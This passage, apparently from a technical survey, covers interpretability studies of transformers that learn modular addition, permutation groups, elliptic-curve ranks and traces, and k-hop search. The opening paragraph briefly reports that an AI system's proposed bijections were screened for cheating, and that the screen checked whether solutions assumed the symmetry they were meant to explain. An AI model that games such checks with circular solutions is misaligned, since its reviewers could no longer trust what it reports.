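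Other researchers have tried to find the bijection without training a model on it. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, include the exchange of area and bounce among 29 open problems for AI systems. They reject solutions that list the words with statistics (i, j) and those with (j, i) and pair them by rank, because this assumes the symmetry it should explain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two hours for each problem, and none of its proposals passed both the automatic checks and a review for cheating. Brown and colleagues had earlier used a language model to evolve programs, which recovered one known bijection in a related problem but did not find this one.

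OpenAI's unreleased models proposed a bijection for the symmetry of Cₙ(q,t), guided by a known algebraic proof. In October 2026 Cainelli and colleagues were still assessing it. The models described the bijection in writing but supplied no code, so the team could not run it through their checker.

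## Modular arithmetic and finite groups

For the zeta map, each row of the cross-attention map highlighted particular letters, and the order of the rows suggested a procedure. The attention maps of a model that adds two numbers contain much less information. The model gives one answer after seeing two inputs, so each head's map is a single proportion, the share of attention on the first number rather than the second. Researchers have still worked out in detail how such models calculate, mostly by studying their token vectors and MLPs.

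### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the model answers at the equals sign. It has four attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers, and an MLP with 512 neurons that use the ReLU function, max(0, z). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The model soon fitted its training pairs, but its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

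The learned algorithm places the numbers on a circle. It uses a whole number k, called a frequency, to set w = 2πk/113, and represents each number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa). Adding b rotates that point by the angle wb.

The rotation formula follows from what happens to the two axes. A rotation by wa takes (1, 0) to (cos wa, sin wa) and (0, 1) to (−sin wa, cos wa). The point for b is cos wb times the first axis plus sin wb times the second, so the rotation takes it to

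cos wb · (cos wa, sin wa) + sin wb · (−sin wa, cos wa)

This must be the point at angle w(a + b), which gives the two addition formulas:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

To score a candidate answer c, the model uses the same identity with a minus sign:

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. Only the addition formulas multiply a term that depends on a by one that depends on b. The scoring step is linear in the two values already computed, so a fixed matrix can perform it.

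On a clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, each step is 30°. In the sum 8 + 6, 8 is the point (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is the point (−1, 0). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. This point is at 60°, so the answer is 2. The candidate 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866 each.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the highest-scoring wrong answers come much closer to the correct answer's score. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 14 · 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore leaves only the correct answer with a high total. The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

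### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly everything in the network is periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, to the table of token vectors and found only six frequencies of noticeable size. Five of them reappear in the matrix that leads from the MLP's neurons to the 113 scores. To within 0.55% of its size, this matrix is a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The neuron combinations that feed these waves match cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) for each frequency w, as expected, up to a constant factor and with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.

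This is closer to a proof of faithfulness than a successful probe, because the network's own output matrix reads off the quantities in question. Ablation then tested whether anything else matters. The loss below measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer, and guessing at random would give 4.73:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by fitted waves of one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
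| All frequencies except the five removed from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| MLP output restricted to the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP output | 5.27 |
| All attention heads set to zero | 24.3 |

The model performs slightly better when everything outside the algorithm is removed, and worse than guessing when the algorithm's own components are removed. Four other seeds gave the same result with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. The general algorithm therefore holds across seeds, but its frequencies have to be read off each network separately.

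### What the attention weights contribute

The last row of the table shows that the model cannot work without attention. Attention must at least carry information about a and b to the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues argue that it also does some of the multiplication.

The equals sign gives itself less than half a per cent of the attention on average, so a head's weights on a and b are ½ + g and ½ − g for some number g. For all four heads, a wave of a single frequency fits g closely:

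g ≈ α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

This explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance. If f(a) and f(b) are the transformed values, the head's output is

(½ + g) f(a) + (½ − g) f(b) = ½(f(a) + f(b)) + g(f(a) − f(b))

Because g depends on the inputs, the second term is a product. Suppose β is 0 and one coordinate of f(a) is sin wa. The second term is then

α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = α(½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a + b))

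The wanted quantity sin w(a + b) appears, along with two other waves that later steps have to remove.

Whether a head really multiplies depends on its values as well as its weights. The heads, numbered from 0, divide as follows:

| Head | Frequency of the attention weights | Frequencies in the values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Mostly 35 |
| 1 | 42 | All five |
| 2 | 52 | Mostly 52 |
| 3 | 42 | All five |

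Heads 0 and 2 produce products at their own frequencies. Heads 1 and 3 have almost the same values but opposite g, so their products cancel and together they contribute f(a) + f(b). Their attention maps show regular waves of frequency 42, but these waves have almost no effect on the sum of the two heads. Nanda and colleagues think heads 1 and 3 only amplify the token vectors, which the training method keeps short.

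Attention therefore supplies products for only two of the five frequencies. The waves at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 reach the MLP as sums, yet cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) come out of the MLP about as cleanly at these frequencies as at 35 and 52, so ReLU must be able to substitute for multiplication.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "clock" for the method of Nanda and colleagues and "pizza" for the method that doesn't multiply in the attention layer. Zhong and colleagues trained models to add modulo 59. One of them, Model A, has constant attention, so every position takes equally from both inputs, whatever they are. (Each weight is 1, so the weights sum to 2 instead of 1.) This fixes g at 0, which removes the product from the head's output, so Model A's attention layer can only add. Another, Model B, has ordinary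 learned attention.

The pizza starts from the same circle and takes the midpoint of the two points. The formulas for sums of cosines and sines give the midpoint as

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, so the network has to double the angle to make these two cases the same and get the answer.

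ReLU can approximate the doubling. Two neurons compute an absolute value, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and |cos t| − |sin t| is never further than about 0.17 from cos 2t. With the axes turned by 45°, the same trick approximates sin 2t. The score for a candidate c is then about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

which is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

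On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 8 + 6 is (−0.75, −0.433), at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the other side of the centre, at 30°, and doubling that angle also gives 60°. With the approximation, the coordinates at the doubled angle for 8 + 6 are 0.317 and 0.612 instead of 0.433 and 0.75. The candidates 1, 2 and 3 score 0.581, 0.689 and 0.612, so 2 still scores highest.

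The method fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 4 + 10 and 3 + 9 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums modulo 12 are 2 and 0. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre and so produce small scores. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. The full model has six circles, three of them with twice the frequency of the other three. Numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are close together at twice that frequency, so one circle produces large scores where the other produces small ones.

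For single circles of Model A, the pizza formula explains about 99.2% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

### From constant to learned attention

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first and second token vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over random inputs and candidate answers. In the pizza algorithm, the score depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the gradients are equal and the average is 1. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answers' scores vary among pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the average standard deviation within these groups, divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference alone determines the score, as the pizza algorithm's extra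 factor would suggest.

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Model B, learned attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Model B clearly differs from the ideal pizza algorithm, and it also differs slightly from the ideal clock algorithm. For an ideal clock, the cosine between the gradients is cos w(a − b), which averages 0 over all pairs.

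To study cases between constant and learned attention, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is the all-ones matrix and α is the "attention rate". Attention is constant at a rate of 0 and fully learned at 1. Among one-layer networks whose token vectors form circles, those with low rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks. They suggest that this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number.

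Whether attention is constant or learned gives some information about the algorithm, even though the attention map doesn't show the algorithm's steps. Constant attention rules out any multiplication of a by b before the MLP, while learned attention allows it but doesn't guarantee it. After several attempts at width 1024, Zhong and colleagues found a network with learned attention that is a pizza by both measurements.

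High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for multiplication by attention than the table might suggest, because it is also common in a network without attention that joins the two token vectors end to end and passes them through one hidden layer. The results also cover only networks with circular token vectors, which were 34% of the successful one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the vectors lie along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

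### Permutations of five objects

The integers modulo n form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity and inverses. The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, in which ab means applying b first and then a. The order matters in this group, so its elements can't be represented as distinct rotations of a circle, as the integers modulo n can.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the rotation idea by replacing angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix M(g) to each group element g so that M(a)M(b) = M(ab). For permutations of five objects, the simplest representation uses 5-by-5 matrices of zeros and ones, where the entry in row k and column i is 1 if g sends object i to k. According to the paper, the network stores the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c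 by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(ab)M(c)⁻¹. For the 5-by-5 matrices, this trace is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other.

Suppose a = 43152 and b = 25134 in one-line notation. Since b sends 1 to 2 and a sends 2 to 3, the product ab sends 1 to 3. Doing the same for the other objects gives ab = 32415. The candidate 32451 agrees with ab on three objects, so it scores 3.

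The 5-by-5 tables split into a constant part and a four-dimensional representation that cannot be split further. There are seven such representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. They correspond to the frequencies in the Fourier account, where cos w(a + b − c) is half the trace of a 2-by-2 rotation matrix. The representation account therefore includes the Fourier account as a special case, and Chughtai and colleagues proposed it as a common algorithm for all groups.

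Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explain similar networks without matrix products. The 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the whole one. The 24 that send 1 to 3 form a coset, a shifted copy of that subgroup. On this account, neurons detect which cosets a and b belong to, and the network infers which cosets contain the product ab. Those cosets show where ab sends each object, which is enough to identify ab.

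A network can test for a coset using only addition and ReLU. Suppose the objects are labeled 1 to 5. In the test for whether ab sends 1 to 3, a contributes the label of the object that it sends to 3, and b contributes minus the label of the object that it sends 1 to. The sum is 0 exactly when these are the same object, and therefore exactly when ab sends 1 to 3. In the example, both labels are 2. When testing whether ab sends 1 to 4, the labels are 1 and 2, so the sum is −1.

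Two ReLU neurons compute the absolute value of each sum, so 50 neurons are enough for the 25 tests of this kind. The algorithm subtracts from each candidate c's score the absolute values for the five tests that c would have to pass. This subtracts nothing from the correct product's score and a positive amount from every other candidate's, such as 2 from 32451's in the example. The algorithm is complete and correct for the group, although trained networks need not use these subgroups or labels.

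The two accounts describe the same task and can predict the same answer for every input, but they conflict over what happens between the token vectors and the final scores. The representation account requires the hidden layer to multiply entries of M(a) by entries of M(b), while the coset account requires only sums and thresholds.

Finding a representation in the weights cannot show which of the two accounts is correct, because both predict the same result in a Fourier analysis. One entry of the 5-by-5 permutation matrix for a records whether a sends i to k, so a neuron that responds only to the coset of permutations sending i to k has weights made up entirely of the constant part and the four-dimensional representation.

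The two accounts differ in what they predict for single neurons. If a neuron's response to a depends only on which object a sends to 3, its input from a can take at most five different values. A general combination of entries from the same representation can take up to 120. Counting these values directly tests whether a neuron works with cosets of the subgroup that fixes 3. Later work has also compared the two accounts by the provable accuracy guarantees each yields for a trained network.

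### Approximate cosets

Because 113 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 113 are the whole group and {0}, so exact cosets cannot explain addition modulo 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) loosens the definition of a coset to cover this case.

In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds to the input a with a wave that repeats every 6 steps. Its responses to 0, 6, 12 and so on are equal, and these numbers form an exact coset. Modulo 67, a wave of the same frequency only nearly repeats every 6 steps. If the response to 0 is 1, the response to 6 is 0.996 and the response to 12 is slightly lower. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers with such similar responses an approximate coset.

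They connect this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number's remainders on division by factors with no common divisor greater than 1 determine its remainder on division by their product. If a number leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must leave 10 on division by 91. Each remainder specifies a coset, and the answer is the one element the cosets share. In a trained network, each frequency picks out an approximate coset that contains a + b, and adding the scores finds where these cosets overlap.

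How many frequencies a network needs follows from one of their theorems. If m frequencies are chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the correct score beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of 0.4. This is close to the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues saw the same growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

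The theorems assume "simple neurons", whose input before ReLU is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. This description fit the first-layer neurons well in every design tested, and replacing the real neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. Later layers of transformers also contain waves in a + b.

McCracken and colleagues found sums of two waves in neurons before ReLU. This is largely consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that neurons contain products of waves after ReLU, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates those products.

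The result is a broad unification but not a very specific one. Any wave is positive on about half of its circle, so simple neurons respond on approximate cosets almost automatically. The scheme also does not specify how a network computes its responses, and McCracken and colleagues say that both clock and pizza circuits could implement it.

### Whether the clock exists

In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, deny that the clock and the pizza are two different circuits. They downloaded one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each network, they collected the inputs to all first-layer neurons over every pair (a, b) and examined the shape these points formed. A clock should give a circle, because the points depend only on a + b. Both networks instead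 gave a filled disc, as expected of a pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. Neurons in the network labelled a clock also responded most strongly when a was close to b, as they do in a pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support this with a theorem. If all neurons are simple and each has the same phase shift for a as for b, the points form a disc. If the two phase shifts are independent, the points form a torus, which is the shape the researchers observed in networks that join the two token vectors end to end. Neither case is a clock, and they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

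Assuming simple neurons already excludes a clock, since a wave in a + b is not a wave in a plus a wave in b. The theorem therefore matters less here than the measurements, and the conclusion depends on how well simple neurons fit. It is also compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured, because gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance concern the final scores, which could differ between two networks whose first layers have the same shape.

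The measurements were on addition modulo 59. In the modulo 113 network, the attention weights of heads 0 and 2 range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and their products with the values are not obviously small. Separating the neurons' inputs at frequencies 35 and 52 into sums and products would show how much the multiplication in these two heads matters.

Much of the original Fourier account has survived these revisions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular token vectors as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, although Zhong and colleagues' many non-circular networks show that this regularity depends on a network's design and training. The findings about the small set of frequencies and the cosine scores also hold. It is now in doubt whether attention does the essential multiplication, since the MLP can produce the same result from sums.

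For other groups, the unification is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues take the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues reported as evidence against a universal algorithm based on representations, and they expect approximate cosets to appear in networks trained on any group. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they acknowledge that they have not examined groups with more internal structure than the cyclic groups but less than the permutation groups.

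## Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve can be written as a long sequence of integers, so a transformer that reads it has an attention map with many columns. Number theorists have a formula, decades older than transformers, for how much each integer should count. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares this formula with a small model's attention, its response to patching and the weights of its neurons. The integers that matter most differ between the comparisons.

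### Traces, rank and a sum over primes

An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 16x + 16, plus one point at infinity. A line through two rational solutions leads to a third, so a few points can generate many others. The rank is the number of independent points that generate infinitely many others. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points. The curve above has rank 1, and (0, 4) generates infinitely many points on it. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

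Counting solutions modulo a prime p is much easier. The trace a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points modulo p, including the one at infinity. For the curve above and p = 5, the values x = 0, 1 and 4 give two solutions each, x = 3 gives one and x = 2 gives none. With the point at infinity, that makes eight points, so a₅ = −2. The curve degenerates at a few primes, which are the prime factors of its conductor, a whole number that roughly measures the curve's complexity. The conductor of this curve is 37.

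Curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo p, and so more negative traces. Mestre (in 1982) and Nagao (in 1992) used this to search for curves of high rank. One of their sums is

S(B) = (1/log B) · Σ a_p · (log p)/p

over all primes p up to B that do not divide the conductor. Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak (2024), in *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums*, cite a proof that if S(B) has a limit as B grows, the limit is ½ − r, where r is the analytic rank, which conjecturally equals the rank. The sum should therefore approach ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1.

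| Prime | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | S(13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (log p)/p | 0.347 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.218 | 0.197 | |
| Traces, conductor 11, rank 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | omitted | 4 | −0.20 |
| Traces, conductor 37, rank 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −5 | −2 | −1.64 |

The two sums are in the right order but far from ½ and −½. Using more primes doesn't always help. For conductors between 40,000 and 45,000, Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak separated rank 0 from rank 1 with a single cut-off on S(B). They classified 98.73% of the curves correctly with primes up to 3,200, but only 97.85% with primes up to 50,000.

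### A transformer for ranks 0 and 1

Konda used 62,298 curves with conductors up to 10,000, of which 30,427 have rank 0 and the rest rank 1. The input for each curve is a row of 128 numbers, aₙ/(2√n) for n from 1 to 128. Dividing by 2√n keeps the entries at prime positions between −1 and 1. The model is an encoder with two layers, each with four heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. A learned marker precedes the row, and the model classifies the curve from the final vector at the marker's position.

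Over 50 seeds, the models correctly classified an average of 98.7% of the rank-0 test curves and 99.5% of the rank-1 test curves. Any two models agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. Much of this agreement follows from their accuracy, since two models that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of the curves. For the detailed analysis, Konda chose the model whose predictions were most typical of the 50.

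### Prime positions

The traces at composite positions follow from those at primes. If m and n have no common factor, then aₘₙ = aₘaₙ, so the curve of conductor 37 has a₆ = (−2)(−3) = 6. For a prime p that does not divide the conductor, the trace at p² is (a_p)² − p, so a₉ = (−3)² − 3 = 6. A model that uses the traces at primes therefore needs little from the other positions.

The attention maps fit this well. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, the marker's position attends more to the average prime position than to the average composite one. The two exceptions are in different models. Averaged over a model's four first-layer heads, attention to prime positions is still at least 2.1 times attention to composite ones in every model, and the median ratio is 6.5. The input doesn't mark which positions are prime, so the models must have learned this pattern in training.

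### The primes 11 and 31

The maps are a poor guide to which primes matter most. In the typical model, Konda patched one position at a time from a rank-0 curve into the run for a rank-1 curve and averaged the normalised effect over 200 pairs.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention in one first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
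| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.016 | negligible |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 receives the most attention but is not among the ten positions with the largest effects, while position 31 has the largest effect and receives almost no attention. Konda takes this as an example of the mismatch between attention and effect that Jain and Wallace had found in text classifiers.

Three composite positions, 9, 25 and 26, are also in the top ten. Two of them are squares of primes, which may not be a coincidence, because the entry at p² can determine whether p divides the conductor when a_p does not. The entry is a_p² if p divides the conductor and a_p² − p otherwise. For example, a curve with a₃ = 1 has a₉ = 1 if 3 divides the conductor and a₉ = −2 if it does not.

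The patching order is also limited evidence. Even the largest effect restores only 3.4% of the difference, and Konda gives no error margins for the individual positions. Patching one position also creates rows that belong to no curve, since a₂₂ keeps its old value when a₁₁ changes. The attention figures come from a single head, so another head might attend to 31. Konda also does not specify whether the patch replaces the vector entering the first layer or the one leaving it. If it replaces the one leaving, the effect would depend on what the second layer reads and should not be compared with first-layer attention.

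The Mestre–Nagao weights for these two primes are consistent with the attention. They are 0.218 for 11 and 0.111 for 31, or a ratio of 0.72 to 0.62 after adjusting for the division by 2√p in the input. A model that simply computed the Mestre–Nagao sum should normally depend more on 11 than on 31.

### Twenty neurons in the second MLP

The difference between the model's scores for rank 0 and rank 1 depends on the marker's final vector. Each head and MLP adds to that vector, so Konda divided the difference (rank 0 minus rank 1) into their separate contributions. Across the 50 models, all the heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in this difference. The second layer's MLP contributes most, on average 7.5 times as much as a single head and 3.2 times as much as the first layer's MLP.

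These figures include only each part's direct contribution to the score. The marker's vector starts out the same for every curve, so the MLPs at that position can get information about the curve only through attention. The heads are therefore necessary, even though their direct contribution is small.

To find the important neurons in the second MLP, Konda sorted all 512 by the gap between their average outputs for rank-0 and rank-1 curves, relative to the spread of the outputs. A logistic regression on the top 20 reached an AUROC of 0.992. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen rank-0 curve gets a higher rank-0 score than a randomly chosen rank-1 curve, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

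This regression is a probe, with weights that Konda fitted afterwards. The model's own output weights are quite different. The ten neurons with the largest weights are all outside the top 100 in Konda's ranking, and the first five of them separate the ranks no better than chance. Using the model's own weights on the 20 neurons where these are largest gives an AUROC of 0.956. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to the same 20 neurons as the probe, but the description of the method implies a different set.)

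However, the model does use the probe's 20 neurons. With the model's own weights, they add an average of 9.71 to the score difference for rank-0 curves and 1.19 for rank-1 curves. Seventeen respond mainly to rank 0 and three to rank 1, but even those three push the score slightly towards rank 0. The model therefore classifies a curve as rank 1 when the push towards rank 0 is missing, not because any of these neurons push towards rank 1.

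Konda reports switching off only one neuron, one of these three, and doing so changed the average score difference by 0.026. Switching off all 20 would show whether the model needs the group, and separately switching off the other 492 would show whether the model can work with the group alone.

### How well the weights match

Konda next fitted each neuron's input before ReLU as a weighted sum of the 31 prime traces, to see what the neuron computes from them. For the neuron that separates the ranks best, this fit explains 89% of the variance. The fit's 31 coefficients have a Pearson correlation of 0.952 with (log p)/p. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only order, is 0.997. Three of the top five neurons have Spearman correlations of at least 0.997, but the other two reach only 0.59 and 0.65.

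The Spearman correlation is weak evidence for the formula. Since (log p)/p decreases from 3 onwards, any weights that decrease steadily from 2 to 127 have a Spearman correlation of 0.9996 with it. The Pearson correlation is not decisive either. A neuron that gave all 31 prime entries of the input equal weight would have coefficients proportional to 1/√p on the raw traces, because the input is divided by 2√p. Those coefficients have a Pearson correlation of about 0.97 with (log p)/p, slightly higher than the real neuron's. The evidence shows that the neuron adds up traces with weights that fall off at larger primes, but not that these are the Mestre–Nagao weights. Comparing several candidate formulas directly would be more informative.

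The sum can't be the whole algorithm. Konda reports an AUROC of about 0.95 for the sum alone, compared with 0.992 for the 20 neurons and at least 0.999 for the full model. Copies of one sum contain no more information than the sum itself, so the improvement must come from how the neurons differ from it and from one another, or from the part of their input that the weighted sums don't explain.

Konda describes the work as apparently the first to identify, inside a transformer, a named mathematical result learned from number-theoretic data. The result is a known heuristic, though, and similar weights had already been found in other networks. In *Predicting root numbers with neural networks*, Pozdnyakov (2024) found filters close to (log p)/p in small convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along their input. In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao Sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks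 for Elliptic Curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) found that their networks' weighting of the primes changed during training. It first followed murmurations, which are oscillations in the average traces of curves of a given rank. For conductors up to 10,000, it later resembled the Mestre–Nagao weights.

In *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums*, Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah (2025) trained the weights directly, which improved rank classification only slightly. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth, was 0.728 with the trained weights and 0.712 with the classical ones.

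The scaffolding map has been proved for every n, but there is no theorem that the sign of a sum over the primes up to 127 determines the rank. The method also gets worse as conductors grow. Pozdnyakov argues heuristically that the range of primes must grow like a power of the conductor. Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah gave a network only the conductor and S(1,000), and it had an MCC of 0.31 for conductors between 10⁸ and 10⁹. A fixed row of 128 traces should therefore stop being enough for large enough conductors, but Konda tested only conductors up to 10,000.

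### Predicting one trace from the others

In an earlier experiment, a transformer appeared to have learned much more than it had. In *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves*, Babei, Charton and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict one of the 25 traces at primes below 100 from the other 24, using about 3.5 million curves with conductors below one million. The model predicted a₉₇, which lies between −19 and 19, correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% for always guessing the most common value. The result was surprising because no efficient method for this task is known.

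The model often predicted the right size for a trace but the wrong sign, and it was best at predicting whether a trace is even or odd. Its token vectors for even and odd numbers formed separate clusters. Babei and colleagues suggested that the model computes the parity first, but said the precise mechanism was still unknown.

Huang, one of the team, later gave the plausible explanation that the model had memorised quadratic twists. The twist of y² = f(x) by a number d is dy² = f(x). If d is a square modulo p, both curves have the same number of points. Otherwise, each x with two solutions on one curve has none on the other, and the trace changes sign. For instance, twisting the curve of conductor 37 by 2 changes a₅ from −2 to 2. Twists therefore have traces of the same absolute value at all but a few primes. The team had kept only one curve from each set with identical traces, but that doesn't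 remove twists.

Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius*, tested how far twists alone could go. Their program contains no neural network. To predict a₉₇ for a test curve, it works as follows:

1. Find the training curves that are twists of the test curve, and take the size of a₉₇ from them.
2. For each of these, record at which of the other 24 primes its signs agree with the test curve's.
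3. Look for pairs of twists in the training data with the same pattern of agreement, and see whether their signs usually agree at 97.
4. Use this to choose the sign, and take a vote if several training curves match. If there is no twist in the training data, draw a value at random from the distribution of a₉₇.

The program reached an MCC of 0.79. The transformer's MCC was 0.47 in the 2025 paper, though Babei, Shah and Kebe quote 0.51 for it. Nearly four fifths of the test curves had a usable match, and on those the program was almost perfect.

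It recognised twists by a fingerprint calculated from much larger primes, which were not in the transformer's input. But the sizes of the traces at the eight largest primes below 100 worked just as well, and the transformer did receive these, with separate tokens for each trace's sign and size. Larger primes make better fingerprints because they divide the conductor less often. This may also explain why, in the 2025 experiments, leaving out large primes usually hurt predictions more than leaving out small ones.

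Babei, Shah and Kebe then tested the transformers only on curves with no twist in the training data:

| Predicted trace | MCC, exact value | MCC, even or odd |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0.102 | 0.303 |
| a₃ | 0.117 | 0.381 |
| a₉₇ | 0.023 | 0.294 |

The ability to predict the exact value of a₉₇ almost disappears. All of these results are still better than chance, and Babei, Shah and Kebe conclude that the transformers also learned something else. But the parity results may partly reflect another kind of repetition. At an odd prime outside the conductor, a_p is even exactly when the cubic f(x) has a root modulo p, and curves that are not twists of each other can have a_p of the same parity at every prime. Babei and colleagues had found only about 0.7 million different parity patterns among 3.6 million curves.

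The test shows that the transformers depended on having seen twists, but not how they recognised them. Babei, Shah and Kebe acknowledge that they could not observe this mechanism directly, and nobody has shown that the transformers' internal steps resemble the program's. The three have since published a dataset with only one curve from each family of twists.

### Twists and duplicates in the rank data

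Konda's data had the same potential problem and a more obvious one. Curves related by an isogeny, a map that preserves their group structure, have identical traces and the same rank, and Konda had kept all of them. Konda therefore divided the test curves into three groups, using the sizes of the traces at the eight largest primes up to 127 to detect twists:

| Related curves in the training data | Share of test curves | Accuracy |
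|---|---|---|
| One with identical traces | 60.4% | 99.7% |
| Apparent twists, but none with identical traces | 23.5% | 98.9% |
| Neither | 16.1% | 98.9% |

The last group contains about 2,000 curves, and the model does as well on them as on curves with a twist in the training data. Twists would not have helped much, because their traces have the same sizes but their ranks can differ. Predicting the most common rank among a curve's apparent twists was right only 50.4% of the time. Exact duplicates seem to help a little, since the error rate is 0.3% for curves that have one and 1.1% for the rest.

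## Graph search and other tasks that take several layers

In some tasks, each step needs the result of the previous one. A transformer can divide these steps among its layers, but each layer's attention map then shows only one step. To read the algorithm from several maps, a researcher has to connect them by working out what earlier layers stored at each position.

### Pointer doubling

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied the k-hop task, whose steps are easy to count. The input is a string of letters. A hop from any position goes back to the previous occurrence of the same letter and then one place to the right. The task is to find the letter reached after k hops.

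The string abcacbabca has an a at position 10. The previous a is at position 7, so the first hop ends at position 8. The next three hops lead to positions 7, 5 and 4, and the answer for k = 4 is a. The table shows where the hops from every position end, with a dash where the chain breaks off:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | c | a | c | b | a | b | c | a |
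| After one hop | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| After two hops | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
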